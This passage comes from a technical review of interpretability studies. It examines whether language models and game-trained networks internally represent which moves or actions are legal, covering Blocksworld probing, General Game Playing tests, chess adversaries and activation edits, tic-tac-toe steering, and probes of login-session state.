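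Separating legality from frequency in training would require legal moves that are absent from the training data or illegal moves that are common in it. The network that Li and colleagues trained without C4 openings is a possible test case, because C4 is a legal first move that was absent from its training data. They measured only whether the network's top prediction was legal, so their results don't show whether C4 received any probability. They also trained a network on about 112,000 championship games, in which many legal moves are improbable because they are bad. They estimated which squares influence each network's predictions. The network trained on random play depended almost entirely on the squares that make the move legal, whereas the championship network also depended on many others. The championship network's top prediction was illegal in 5.17% of positions. Probing it with poor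 but legal moves would show whether a legality probe detects what the rules allow or what strong players tend to do. *From States to Dynamics* probes only the network trained on random play.

Networks trained on records of chess games have similar representations of the board, but they can't take instructions either. OthelloGPT can't be given a rule such as "corners are off limits", because its vocabulary contains only squares and a token for passing. Even the MetaOthello networks can only apply one of two sets of rules, both learned from millions of games during training. An instruction-tuned model given the same rule has to infer from the words, during a single run, which moves are now illegal, even though its training may well have taught it that corners are excellent moves.

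## Valid and invalid actions in planning puzzles and rule-described games

The natural next experiment is to give an instruction-tuned model the rules of a game in its prompt and fit a legality probe to its hidden states, without further training the model. A search of the literature found no study that does this. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* probes a language model for the legality of whole boards rather than moves. Emami and colleagues probe for the validity of single actions, but in a fine-tuned model. The evidence about unmodified models working from written rules is behavioural. Researchers ask the model for the legal moves in a given state and compare its answer with a program's.

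### A blocks puzzle by hand

In Blocksworld, a robot hand moves lettered blocks one at a time until they form the stacks described in the goal. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) lists the four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. "Pick up" takes a block from the table, and "unstack" takes it off another block. Each action has preconditions, facts that must hold for the action to be valid. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025), which trains models to check preconditions one by one, gives three for picking up block B: B is clear (nothing is on top of it), B is on the table, and the hand is empty.

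If A, B and C all start on the table with the hand empty, whether "pick up B" is valid later depends on what has happened since.

| Actions so far | B is clear | B is on the table | Hand is empty | "Pick up B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | yes | yes | yes | valid |
| pick up A | yes | yes | no | invalid |
| pick up A, stack A on C | yes | yes | yes | valid |
| pick up A, stack A on B | no | yes | yes | invalid |
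| pick up B, stack B on C | yes | no | yes | invalid |

The earlier action "pick up A" makes "pick up B" invalid, because the hand is now full. Stacking A on C makes "pick up B" valid again, but stacking A on B does not, even though the two histories differ by only one letter. The candidate action, "pick up B", is worded the same in all five rows, so a probe can only label them all correctly by using information about the state.

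In the last row, the hand could lift B, but that action is "unstack B from C" in this puzzle. So "pick up B" is invalid only because of how the action is defined.

These rules also make valid actions rare. With n blocks there are 2n² possible actions: n ways to pick up, n ways to put down, and n(n − 1) ways each to stack and unstack. At most n are valid at any moment, because an empty hand can take any clear block, and a full hand can put its block down or stack it on any clear block. With five blocks, at least 45 of the 50 actions are invalid, which is why Emami and colleagues use F1 rather than accuracy.

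### Probing a fine-tuned planner

Emami and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2, some on Blocksworld puzzles with three to five blocks and others on a simplified version of Logistics, a puzzle in which an airplane carries packages between locations. They also tried fine-tuning Llama 3 and training a small transformer from scratch, but neither learned to plan well enough to be worth probing, so all the results come from Gemma 2.

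Each training text consists of a goal, a starting state and a list of valid actions, written in a formal notation such as "(pick-up b)". The text doesn't state the actions' preconditions, so the model has to learn the rules from examples, as OthelloGPT did, although it starts with what Gemma has already learned from ordinary text.

The researchers trained three copies of the model on each of three kinds of plans. The first kind came from a standard planning program, whose short, purposeful solutions they call optimal plans. The second kind was random walks, which are sequences of randomly chosen valid actions. The third was random walks that never return to an earlier state, which cover more of the puzzle's possible states. On 166 new puzzles of the same size, these models reached the goal 97–100% of the time.

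The probe's examples are the model's own partial solutions, each extended by one possible next action. In the three-block puzzle, after "pick up A, stack A on C", two of the 18 candidate actions are valid: "pick up B" and "unstack A from C". Averaging the hidden states over the added action's tokens is rather imprecise, because the token "pick-up" comes before the block's name and only the later tokens can reflect whether the complete action is valid.

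In every fine-tuning setup, the probes' F1 on the test examples reached about 1.0 by the middle layers and stayed there. It was lower in the early layers, as one would expect if the model has to combine the action with the state over several steps. Training the model to write out the full state after every action made no significant difference to the validity probes.

An F1 near 1.0 isn't conclusive here because the paper doesn't report an input baseline and Blocksworld allows shortcuts. If the last action was "pick up B", the next one has to put B down or stack it on something. In a five-block puzzle, this rule narrows 50 candidates to 5, of which between 2 and 5 are valid. Labelling all five "valid" would give an F1 between 0.57 and 1, without any information about which blocks are clear. The shortcut is much less useful when the hand is empty, so it can't account for the whole result,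 but it makes a good part of the score easy to get. The researchers also split their data at random and don't say whether they kept all candidates from one partial plan on the same side of the split.

The most important missing comparison is with the original Gemma, on which Emami and colleagues report no probe. The fine-tuning may have created the representation, or it may only have made use of one that was already there. They cite a 2024 study in which language models without such fine-tuning were poor at predicting which actions are valid, but that study looked only at the models' answers. Fine-tuning can greatly improve performance. On *GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of tasks in simulated environments, it raised a small Qwen model's success rate on direct commands from 0.6% to 76.3%.

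### Valid actions that the model would not choose

The models fine-tuned on optimal plans make it possible to separate an action's legality from the model's next choice, because they put nearly all their probability on one action when several are valid.

Emami and colleagues ranked the candidate actions in each test puzzle by the average log probability of their tokens, then counted the puzzles in which every valid action ranked above every invalid one. This was true of about 81% of puzzles for models trained on random walks, about 29% for models trained on random walks without repeated states, and only about 9% for models trained on optimal plans. The models trained on optimal plans gave a negligible probability to every action, valid or invalid, except the one they would choose. Yet the probes on these same models reached an F1 of about 1.0.

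This is the best evidence in the study that the probes pick up something other than the model's next choice, though the real contrast is probably smaller than the reported one. With 3 valid and 47 invalid actions, there are 141 pairs to rank, and a single mistake fails the puzzle. The probe also learns from labelled examples, whereas the log probabilities are used without any fitting. Comparing the two by AUROC would be fairer.

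The fine-tuning data also introduce a confound, shared with the Othello experiments, because they contain only valid actions. Training on optimal plans includes many examples of picking up a clear block, though not at this point in this puzzle, but no examples of picking up a covered block. The probe may therefore be separating familiar combinations of state and action from unfamiliar ones.

Li, Cao and Cheung distinguish general abstractions of a state, which help predict future states, from goal-oriented ones, which guide the next actions. A model that only has to produce the optimal next action could do so without representing whether the other actions are valid. The probes still find validity in these models, which suggests either that the models keep more information than the goal requires, or that the original Gemma already represented validity and fine-tuning didn't remove it.

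Asking for a good action can also make a model worse at finding a valid one. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) tested Qwen3 14B, which can reason in text before answering, on planning tasks. With this reasoning switched on, the model did better when asked to name all possible actions than when asked for the next action towards the solution. Adding hand-written guidance to the prompt also improved the results, which the paper treats as a sign that such scores are fragile.

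### Puzzles larger than those in training

Emami and colleagues also tested the Blocksworld models on puzzles with six to ten blocks, more than any in their training data. The models trained on random walks solved none of them. Those trained on optimal plans solved 59% of the six-block puzzles and 6% of the ten-block ones, and those trained on random walks without repeated states solved 53% and 0%. The validity probes still scored well on all three kinds of model, including the one that solved no puzzles.

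The researchers take this as a mismatch between what the models represent and what they generate. They may be right, but the paper leaves two details of the method unclear. It doesn't make clear whether the probes trained on small puzzles were applied unchanged to the large ones or new probes were fitted, and only applying them unchanged would test transfer. The researchers also restrict their analysis to plans without any invalid action. If they did so here too, few plans were left to probe at ten blocks, where only 4% of plans from the models trained without repeated states and 10% from the models trained on optimal plans were valid. The probes would then have been shown to work only on the puzzles that the models handled best.

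### Listing legal moves from written rules

Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, tested models with the rules in the prompt. They used General Game Playing, a research framework in which a program receives the rules of a game only when it is about to play. The rules are written in a logical notation called the Game Description Language. A rule might allow a player to mark a cell if the cell is blank and it's that player's turn. Anything the rules don't make true counts as false, so an action is illegal unless a rule makes it legal.

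The researchers gave four instruction-following models the complete rules of 35 games and a current state, and asked for every legal move. None of the models had extra training on the games. The study measures the share of answers that match the correct list exactly, and the overlap (Jaccard index) between the model's list and the correct one, which is the number of moves that appear in both divided by the number that appear in either. If a position has 20 legal moves and the model lists 18 of them and nothing else, the overlap is 0.9 but the answer doesn't count as exact.

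| Exact lists of legal moves | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubik's Cube | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Connect Four | 100% | 95% | 75% | 0% |
| Pac-Man | 100% | 75% | 90% | 0% |
| Checkers | 80% | 30% | 5% | 0% |
| Othello | 45% | 20% | 85% | 0% |
| Chess | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All 35 games | 84% | 69% | 71% | 14% |
| Average overlap, all games | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.49 |

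The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The variation between games is more instructive. Llama 3.3 got the list exactly right at least once in only six games, and never did in 29. One of the six was Rubik's Cube, where every face can always be turned, so a model can list the legal moves without using the state. Llama 3.3 is the only one of the four models that isn't built to reason at length before answering, and the models were told to give the list without any explanation, which probably accounts for part of the gap between Llama 3.3 and the other three.

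Requiring a model to list exactly the legal moves is a harsh test when there are many moves to judge. A model that judged each of 30 moves correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole list right in about 55% of positions. Playing legally requires only one legal move per turn, and some models in *LUDOBENCH* (2026), a test based on the board game Ludo, almost never choose an illegal move.

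All four models were better at predicting the result of a given move than at listing the legal moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the next state exactly in 96% of cases. Even in chess, it did so in 85% of cases, but it listed the legal moves correctly in only 15%. Świechowski and colleagues suggest this is because a state forms one coherent whole, whereas each legal action is a separate item. A simpler explanation is that most of a chess position stays the same after a move, so a model can copy most of the answer from the prompt.

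Some of the mistakes suggest that the models rely on how such games usually work. The written rules of a farming game omit two common-sense constraints. Gemini 2.5 Pro could point out the gap when the researchers asked about it, but the models predicted what happens next as though the missing constraints applied. In another game, where pieces can only move horizontally or vertically, the models sometimes proposed diagonal moves.

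Telling a model which moves are legal may also help it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) fine-tuned a model to play tic-tac-toe through reinforcement learning, and the model's average return was 0.75 when the prompt listed the legal moves (the empty squares) and 0.45 when it didn't. This evidence is indirect because the return measures success in the game rather than legality, but the paper attributes the drop to the model failing to identify the appropriate actions on its own.

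All of this is little evidence about hidden states. A reasoning model can check the rules one at a time in text and arrive at a correct list, even if its hidden states didn't distinguish legal from illegal moves when it first read the position. Researchers would need to probe such a model at several points in its reasoning.

### Familiar games under unfamiliar names

A model that lists a rook's legal moves may be applying the rules in the prompt or recalling chess. Świechowski and colleagues tried to distinguish the two by changing every name in the rules except the notation's keywords, while keeping the game's logic the same. They replaced each name with a numbered placeholder ("term12"), an unrelated word or a random string of characters.

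The reported results for these versions cover only a different task, predicting the state after a series of moves, so it is unknown how much the renaming affects lists of legal moves. After five moves, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the state exactly in 73% of cases with the original names, 64% with random strings, 58% with placeholders and 52% with unrelated words. The difference between original names and random strings wasn't statistically significant for this model. Unrelated words were probably the hardest because they bring in meanings that have nothing to do with the game.

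The paper calls the overall loss mild, which is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro but not for GPT-OSS 120B. The latter's score fell from 39% to 8% when placeholders or random strings replaced the original names, and to 1% when unrelated words did. It had done well at listing legal moves under the original names, so good performance on a familiar game doesn't guarantee that a model can work from the rules alone.

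*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) found less of an effect. It reworded the rules of tic-tac-toe and of Nim, a game about taking objects from piles, describing the states and actions quite differently but keeping each game's structure. Models played 100 games under each wording, and their results stayed much the same. But their written reasoning shows that they often recognised the original game. A model that recognises tic-tac-toe can rely on what it learned in training, so rewording a famous game is a weak test of whether it follows the rules it is given. Changing one of the rules would be a stronger test.

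### Validity, or the facts behind it

A probe for validity could succeed even if the model represents only facts about the state, because the probe could compute validity from those facts. For example, the action "pick up B" is valid when three facts hold. If the hidden state encodes each fact as 1 for true and 0 for false, a linear probe for this one action can add them up and classify the action as valid whenever the total exceeds 2.5.

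This doesn't work for a single probe that must cover all actions, as in Emami and colleagues' work. The hand must be empty to pick B up and full to put B down, so no single weight on "the hand is empty" is right for both. Whether A is clear matters for picking up A but not for picking up B. As in the card game with two rules, a linear probe would fail if the hidden state stored the action and the puzzle state separately. Near-perfect probes are therefore good evidence that the fine-tuned model combines the two, although a comparison with an untrained network would strengthen this evidence.

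That combination needn't produce a general signal for "valid". The model could have a separate detector for each kind of invalid action, such as picking up a covered block or putting down a block that the hand isn't holding. A linear probe could add up their outputs and score just as well. OthelloGPT seems to identify legal moves through many small detectors of this kind. Using the cases in the blocks table, one could train the probe on actions that fail because the hand is full, then test it on actions that fail because the block is covered. The probe should still work if it learned a general validity direction, but not if it learned only a detector for full hands. Emami and colleagues don't report a test like this.

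Separate probes for individual facts about the state could read perfectly whether the hand was empty, but they did poorly on which block was on which. Unstacking A from B is valid only if A is on B, yet the validity probes did not do poorly. This suggests that validity is not simply read off a linear encoding of which block is on which.

That argument is weaker than it looks. The fact probes predict the state after the action, whereas validity depends on the state before it. The fact probes also seem to have had far less training data, with about 130 examples (one per plan), compared with one per candidate action in every plan for validity. "A is on B" is false for most pairs of blocks, which makes a high F1 harder to reach. Emami and colleagues suggest that the balance of true and false labels may explain the differences between facts.

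*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) studies networks trained on chess. It computes which change to the hidden state used to predict the next move would most affect a probe for the board, and which would most affect the prediction. These two directions were almost perpendicular across 10,000 games per network. Training a network to report the board as well as the next move also did very little to prevent illegal moves. The paper concludes that reporting the board and predicting the next move use independent parts of the representation.

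Two unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular, so the finding means only that no link was visible. It also covers only the last hidden state before the prediction. By then, the network may already have used the board to work out the legal moves, and the board information that remains may no longer affect the prediction. When researchers edited OthelloGPT's representation of the board in earlier layers, the predicted moves changed accordingly.

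Researchers could make the same kind of edit in Blocksworld by changing the hidden states so that they represent B as covered before the model processes "pick up B". They could then check whether the validity probe switches to "invalid" and whether the model stops choosing the action. Emami and colleagues made no such edits, and they say it's unclear whether the representations they found play any part in the model's planning.

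## Models that separate legal from illegal and still break the rules

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* studies tic-tac-toe in three small instruction-tuned models, trained further by reinforcement learning that rewarded good moves. Probes separate possible boards from impossible ones with a perfect AUROC, yet the models propose moves on both, so it is also unclear here whether a model acts on what a probe can read.

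### Impossible boards in tic-tac-toe

This experiment concerns legal positions, not legal moves. A board with two X's and no O can't arise in a game, because the players take turns, but putting an O on any of its seven empty squares breaks no rule. The models name an ordinary move on impossible boards, much as they do on possible ones. To show that a model ignores what it represents, the task would need a right answer for impossible boards, such as pointing out that they are impossible. The models weren't trained to do that. The paper therefore treats continued play as the expected result, and it presents the test as illustrative rather than as evidence about whether the models encode the rules.

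The perfect AUROC is also less impressive than it looks, because a classifier could come close to it just by counting X's and O's. X moves first, so a possible board has as many X's as O's, or one more. Of the 19,683 ways to mark the nine squares or leave them blank, 6,046 meet this condition, and 5,478 of those can arise in a game. The remaining 568 of the 6,046 are impossible for another reason, such as both players having three in a row. The study uses 5,000 impossible boards, so at least 4,432 of them (89%) have the wrong number of X's and O's. A classifier that only counted pieces would therefore reach an AUROC of at least 0.94. The paper doesn't report how much of the separation comes from these counts.

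The probe's score was already perfect before the reinforcement learning. (The paper calls the model at this stage the "base model", but it is the instruction-tuned one.) Before that training, the largest of the three models, a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, named a legal move only 11.7% of the time. It had to answer with a number from 1 to 18, where 1 to 9 stand for an X on each square and 10 to 18 for an O, so a player with four legal moves would find one 22% of the time by guessing. After training on legal moves, the model named one 100% of the time. A probe can therefore identify possible boards perfectly whether the model names legal moves rarely or always. The trained model's rate fell to 66% when the prompt drew the board with text characters instead of describing it in words.

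The researchers also analyzed the same hidden states with sparse autoencoders, which they trained on general web text so that the features wouldn't simply reflect tic-tac-toe. They then mapped the boards in two dimensions according to these features. On the map, impossible boards lie close to possible boards with similar rows, columns or diagonals instead of forming a separate group.

The map and the probe results are consistent with each other. A probe can use any direction that separates the two labels, even if the hidden states differ only slightly along it, whereas the map mostly reflects larger differences. If the model treats boards with similar lines alike, it would plausibly also continue an impossible board as it would a similar possible one. But autoencoders trained on web text may have no feature for something as specialised as an impossible board, and reducing the features to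 two dimensions loses more information, so the map can't rule out a role for legality.

### Forcing illegal moves in chess

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* is a better test because its networks do break the rules. The researchers trained 24 networks from scratch, using only chess games. In ordinary games, the networks with the most training data make legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time.

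The researchers then had an adversary play White against each network. The adversary makes only legal moves, but it chooses them to get the network to reply with an illegal one. For each legal move, its strongest version checks how much probability the network would give to its most likely illegal reply, then plays the move that makes this probability highest. Play continues until the network's top choice is illegal or the game ends.

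The attack succeeded in 97% of games against a network trained on 10 million random games. Against a network trained on 16 million human games, it succeeded in just under 40%, but this rose to 86% when the game began with 60 random legal moves instead of a familiar opening. The second network's good record in ordinary games therefore depended partly on the positions being familiar. The researchers also counted a milder error as a success for the attack, which was wrongly predicting the end of the game. These predictions made up about half of the successes against the network trained on random games.

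In a second version of the attack, White picks the legal move after which a linear board probe is most wrong. This tests whether the network's illegal replies come from a wrong internal representation of the board. If the network chose its moves using the board state that the probe decodes, the attack should produce many illegal replies. The attack made the probe less accurate, but against all 12 networks trained on random games, it caused fewer illegal replies than random moves by White did.

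When this second attack did force an illegal move, the researchers checked whether the move would have been legal on the board as the probe read it. If the network had applied the rules correctly to a wrong board, the move would usually have been legal on that board. Between 2% and 58% of the forced illegal moves were, depending on the network, and fewer than 20% were for every network trained on one of the three largest sets of games. Most of these illegal moves, then, were also illegal on the board that the probe read, and the network played them anyway. The paper's text describes this figure the other way round from the table's caption, but only the caption fits the paper's argument. The researchers report no such figures for the stronger attack.

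The nearly perpendicular directions described earlier are the gradients of the probe and the move predictor, and their average cosine is between 0 and about 0.03. For networks trained to predict the next move of random games, this is weak evidence about legality, because the gradient of the prediction points towards the move that was played and away from the other likely moves, nearly all of which are also legal. Even a network that relied completely on its board representation could not predict which of those moves came next.

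The strongest attack produced more mistakes about the rules than the weaker attacks did, such as moving a piece that has to stay put because the king is in check, or jumping over other pieces. In these cases the network chooses a piece that it does have on the board but moves it illegally. A wrong representation of the board could also cause some of these errors. But a network can easily have the position right and the legal moves wrong, and a board probe would still score it as fully correct.

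### Editing the board that a probe reads

Another chess study seems to point the other way. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-layer network on 94 million online games and edited its hidden states using the directions from a linear board probe. In one example, White has moved a pawn to e4 and Black has replied with a pawn to d5. The network gave 76% of its probability to White's pawn capturing Black's. The researchers then edited the hidden state to represent Black's pawn on e5 instead, directly in front of White's, where the e4 pawn has no legal move. After the edit, the network put 76% on moving the d2 pawn and almost none on moving the e4 pawn.

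They made almost 500,000 simpler edits of this kind, each removing only the piece on the square that the network was most likely to name next. Then they added up the probability that the network gave to moves that were legal on the edited board.

| Edit | Probability on moves legal on the edited board |
|---|---|
| None | 41.0% |
| Directions from sparse autoencoders | about 41% |
| Directions from the linear probe | 88.8% |

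The paper's abstract calls the 88% and 41% success rates, but they are average probabilities, not the share of edits that worked. The 41% doesn't show success either, because the unedited network scores the same. That network typically gives about 60% of its probability to its most probable move, which becomes illegal when the piece disappears, and most of the rest to moves that remain legal. The autoencoder edits had a statistically detectable effect, but it was too small to matter.

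The linear probe's edits had an effect specific to their direction. When Davis and colleagues used the probe's direction, the network's top choice stayed the same in only 0.05% of cases, compared with 98.75% when they added a random vector of the same length. The autoencoders' failure is probably due more to the autoencoders than to the network. Probes based on their features were already poor at reading the board, and at best matched a linear probe on the network's third layer.

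However, the 88.8% doesn't show that the network recalculated the legal moves for a changed board. An edit that only stopped it from naming one square would score just as well, because nearly all the remaining probability was already on legal moves, and scaling it up to 100% would give a score close to perfect. The two-pawn example is stronger evidence, because White's pawn stays on e4 and only the squares around it change, but it is a single position.

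Both studies can be right, mainly because they examine different layers. In the adversarial study, the probes read the last layer, so no later layer could work out the legal moves from the board. Davis and colleagues' probes read the board best around layers 7 and 8, and their edits reached layers early enough for later layers to use the changes, as did the successful edits in Othello.

The studies also test different things about the board representation. The edits test whether changing the represented position changes the predicted move, while the attack searches for positions where the network makes errors and tests whether a misread board caused them. A network could rely on its board representation for nearly every move and still mishandle checks in unusual positions, in which case the edits would change its predictions and the attack would also succeed.

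### How often instruction-tuned models break the rules

None of these chess networks can follow instructions. For instruction-following models, the evidence on illegal moves comes only from their answers. *LUDOBENCH* gives models the rules of Ludo, the positions of the pieces and a roll of the die, and asks which of up to four pieces to move. The prompt doesn't list the legal moves, so the models have to work them out.

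| Model | Illegal moves in Ludo |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | under 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | under 1% |
| Qwen-Plus | 4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39% |

The averages don't show how specific some of the failures are. Nearly all of Qwen-Plus's illegal moves break a single rule, that a piece needs an exact roll to finish. When the roll would take a piece too far, the model chose an illegal move 43% of the time, but it made no illegal moves in 9 of the 11 kinds of situation. Qwen 2.5 7B, the worst model overall, made no illegal moves in the situations with a six. A six lets a player either bring out a new piece or move one already on the board. A low rate of illegal moves may therefore only mean that few of the available choices were illegal.

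Chess leaves far more room for error. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tests five models on 1,500 positions, asking for the strongest move in each. A third of the positions are common in master games, a third come from playing 20 random moves, and a third have pieces placed at random. Each prompt describes the full position, so the models don't have to keep track of a game.

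| Illegal moves in chess | Common positions | After random moves | Scattered pieces | All positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | | | at least 70% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o | | | at least 70% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | | | at least 70% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% | 20.0% |

The paper shows the rates for the blank cells only in a chart, and the overall rates for Claude and Gemini are averages of the three columns. Answers without a readable move also count as illegal. This matters mostly for Claude Opus 4.6, where they made up 14.4% of all answers and almost half of those counted as illegal. Newer models may well do better than any of these.

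The rules are the same in every column, and Pleiss and colleagues consider the rise in illegal moves their best evidence that the models depend on familiar patterns. They have a point, but they acknowledge that the three groups differ in more than familiarity. When pieces are scattered at random, the player to move is probably in check more often, and a player in check can't legally make most moves that would otherwise be allowed.

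The rate of illegal moves also depends heavily on how much a model reasons before it answers. All the models in the table ran with as little reasoning as possible. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 lost an average of 299 points in the scattered positions. Each illegal move is scored as a loss of 1,000 points, so it made illegal moves in at most 30% of those positions. Many of the illegal moves in the table therefore reflect what a model does when it has to answer immediately, which is also the condition that most probing experiments study.

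Neither study examined hidden states, so nobody knows whether these models represented their illegal moves as illegal. To find out, researchers would need to train a legality probe on an open model that often breaks the rules, then apply it to the illegal moves the model chose. If the probe labelled most of those moves illegal, the model would have had the relevant information and played them anyway, whereas if it labelled them legal, the model would have represented the rules or the position incorrectly.

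### Beliefs that hardly change the choice

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) comes closer to this kind of test, though it is about hidden facts rather than rules. Instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played repeated games with two actions, a version of poker, and a word game in which one player secretly doesn't know the word. In each game, a player has to infer something it can't see, such as how often the opponent chooses action A.

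Suppose action A earns you 10 points if your opponent also plays A and nothing otherwise, while B always earns 4. You should choose A if you believe your opponent plays A 70% of the time, because you would expect 7 points from it, but choose B if you believe it's 20%, because you would expect only 2 points from A. Sobotka and colleagues trained linear probes to read such beliefs from a model's hidden state just before it acts, and also asked the models directly. In four of five comparisons, the probe was closer to the truth than the model's own answer.

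The models made poor use of this information. In about 95% of games, they would have earned more points by choosing the best action for the beliefs that the probes decoded. Steering the hidden states towards a particular belief only weakly affected the models' actions. Writing the belief into the prompt affected their actions more, but didn't consistently earn them more points. This last result suggests that part of the problem is choosing a good action based on a belief, since the models almost certainly had access to a belief stated in the prompt.

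A legality signal might be easier for a model to use than a belief about an opponent, because the model only has to rule out a move rather than weigh the belief against the payoffs. The weak steering effects in strategic games therefore don't imply that steering legality would fail.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* reports a steering experiment that is closer to testing legality. X and O use different numbers for their moves, so a legal answer depends on whose turn it is. Probes identified whose turn it was with perfect accuracy in all three models. The researchers took the average difference between hidden states with X to move and with O to move, and added multiples of it at each of six layers. The model never switched from one player's numbers to the other's. Random vectors of the same length disrupted its answers when they were long enough, so additions at these layers could affect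 the output. The steering may have failed because the prompt states whose turn it is and later layers read it again from there.

### Why a readable distinction may not govern the move

The simplest explanation for such results is that the model doesn't use the representation. In the adversarial chess study, one network learned to report the board as well as the next move, and in ordinary games it got practically every square right. The strongest attack still succeeded against it in 98% of games. Training required the board to be readable at the last layer, but didn't require the network to use that copy to choose its moves. It's hard to prove that a model doesn't use a representation, though, because steering can also fail when the direction is slightly wrong or the intervention is too weak.

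The probe may also compute an answer that the model never does. For some labels, it only needs to add up many small clues. Sobotka and colleagues checked for this with a linear predictor that received only the facts stated in the prompt. The predictor stayed close to chance for the opponent's type and for the game's equilibrium (the pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing theirs alone), so the model must have computed part of the answer. For how often the opponent plays A, the predictor was nearly as accurate as the probe, because counting the opponent's past moves already gives a good estimate. If the model never formed this estimate, it had no belief to ignore.

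In other cases the model may use the information at a different layer or token from the one that researchers tested. The tic-tac-toe study used 100 pairs of boards that differ in the position of one piece and have different best moves. While the model processed one board, the researchers replaced its hidden state at the answer's position with the one from the other board. At layer 25 of 28, this made the model play the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without the replacement. At layers 13, 17 and 21 it made no difference. The replacement at layer 17 probably had no effect because later layers were still collecting information about the original board from the words of the prompt. Somebody who had tested only that layer might have concluded instead that the model ignores the board.

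This test is also ambiguous, because the model may have already chosen a move by layer 25, and the replacement would then transfer that choice rather than information about the board. But in that case, a hidden state from an unrelated board should also have transferred its move, which happened in only 12 of 100 cases. The effect therefore seems to depend on the two boards being nearly alike, and the paper doesn't explain why. The right token is even harder to find in models that reason in text before they answer, because the decision may form partway through the reasoning.

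Other signals may also outweigh the legality signal even when the model uses it. When a chess model is asked for the strongest move, many features of the position can favor a capture, and a weak signal that the capture is illegal may not be enough to prevent it. In a cruder example, Sobotka and colleagues found that their models tended to prefer one action letter over the other regardless of the payoffs. Similarly, the Manhattan taxi network made many of its illegal turns because signals for other intersections outweighed the one for the taxi's real location.

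If the legality signal competes with other influences on the model's choice, then among illegal moves that are otherwise equally attractive, the model should choose those the probe marks as clearly illegal less often than borderline ones. Strengthening the signal should also make illegal moves gradually rarer, even in positions where the model continues to choose them. If the model doesn't use the signal, neither should happen. Instruction-tuned models that play chess would be good subjects for this experiment because they still make many illegal moves at low reasoning settings.

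## Permissions that depend on a state the prompt never names

A chess prompt can describe the whole position, so the model only has to apply the rules to it. Many everyday permissions depend on earlier events instead. Your permission to edit a file, for example, can depend on whether you have logged in, logged out again or mistyped your password too often. A record of the session may list all these events without stating whether you are now logged in or locked out, so the model has to infer this before it can judge your next request.

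### A login session as a finite-state machine

Suppose a system always allows reading, allows writing only after a successful login, and locks a user out permanently after three failed attempts. Logging out resets the count of failures to zero. A short session might run like this:

| Event | State after the event | Is "write" legal next? |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | zero failures | no |
| login fails | one failure | no |
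| login succeeds | logged in | yes |
| write | logged in | yes |
| log out | zero failures | no |
| write | rule broken | no |

Two write requests can be identical word for word, but only the first is allowed if the user logs out before the second.

The login system is a finite-state machine, or finite automaton. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) defines one by a set of states, a set of symbols, a function that gives the next state for each state and symbol, a start state and a set of accepting states. Here the symbols are events, and the states are "logged in", "locked", "rule broken" and three logged-out states with zero, one or two failures. A session can never leave "rule broken", and an event is legal if it doesn't lead there.

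*Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the Myhill–Nerode theorem to language models. The theorem determines how many states a machine needs by assigning two histories to the same state if every possible continuation has the same outcome after both. "Two failures" and "locked" must be separate states because another login attempt is legal only in the first. "One failure" and "two failures" allow the same next events, but they are also separate states because another failed attempt leads to "locked" only from "two failures". A probe trained only on which events are legal next could therefore score perfectly without distinguishing one failure from two.

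Programmers use the term typestate when the operations available on an object depend on its state. According to *Concordat* (2026), almost every deployed framework for AI agents offers the model all its tools at every turn and relies on the system prompt to make the model use them in the right order. *Concordat* proposes software that tracks the state and withholds any tools it doesn't allow. Without such software, compliance depends on the model working out the state.

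### The login experiment

A non-peer-reviewed forum post from August 2026 describes a test of whether a small model tracks the state of this login machine. The post calls the model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the name of the base model, so the findings may not apply to instruction-tuned models. The model read about 4,000 artificial sessions of tool calls, results and irrelevant text, but never acted in them. The third failed login produced the same error message as the first two, so nothing in the text indicated a lockout. The experimenters recorded the model's hidden state after each event and used logistic regression to predict from it which of the six states the session was in. No session appeared in both the training and test data.

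The probe was right 88.6% of the time. Always guessing the most common state would score 20%, but a classifier given only the text of the session reached 76.9%, so the words alone explain much of the result. The experimenters then looked at cases where the same events in a different order would lead to a different state. The probe scored 80.8% on these cases, where no method that ignores order can exceed 60.4%. An untrained network did much worse.

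This shows that the probe isn't just counting events over the whole session. It could still be relying on recent events, because the latest successful login or logout is often enough to tell whether somebody is logged in.

Further checks weakened the result. The experimenters trained probes on meaningless labels tied to the phrasing and found that high scores in early layers came partly from memorised wording, so they switched from layer 4, which had the best accuracy, to layer 18. The probe there identified "zero failures" and "logged in" about 96% of the time, but "two failures" only 70% of the time, mostly because it confused that state with "locked". The difference between those two states determines whether the user may try to log in again. In cases where order matters, the probe distinguished them with only 50.8% accuracy, which is about chance, and no other layer did meaningfully better.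 Accuracy was 56% in a second set of sessions, which used different wording and stated the rules at the start.

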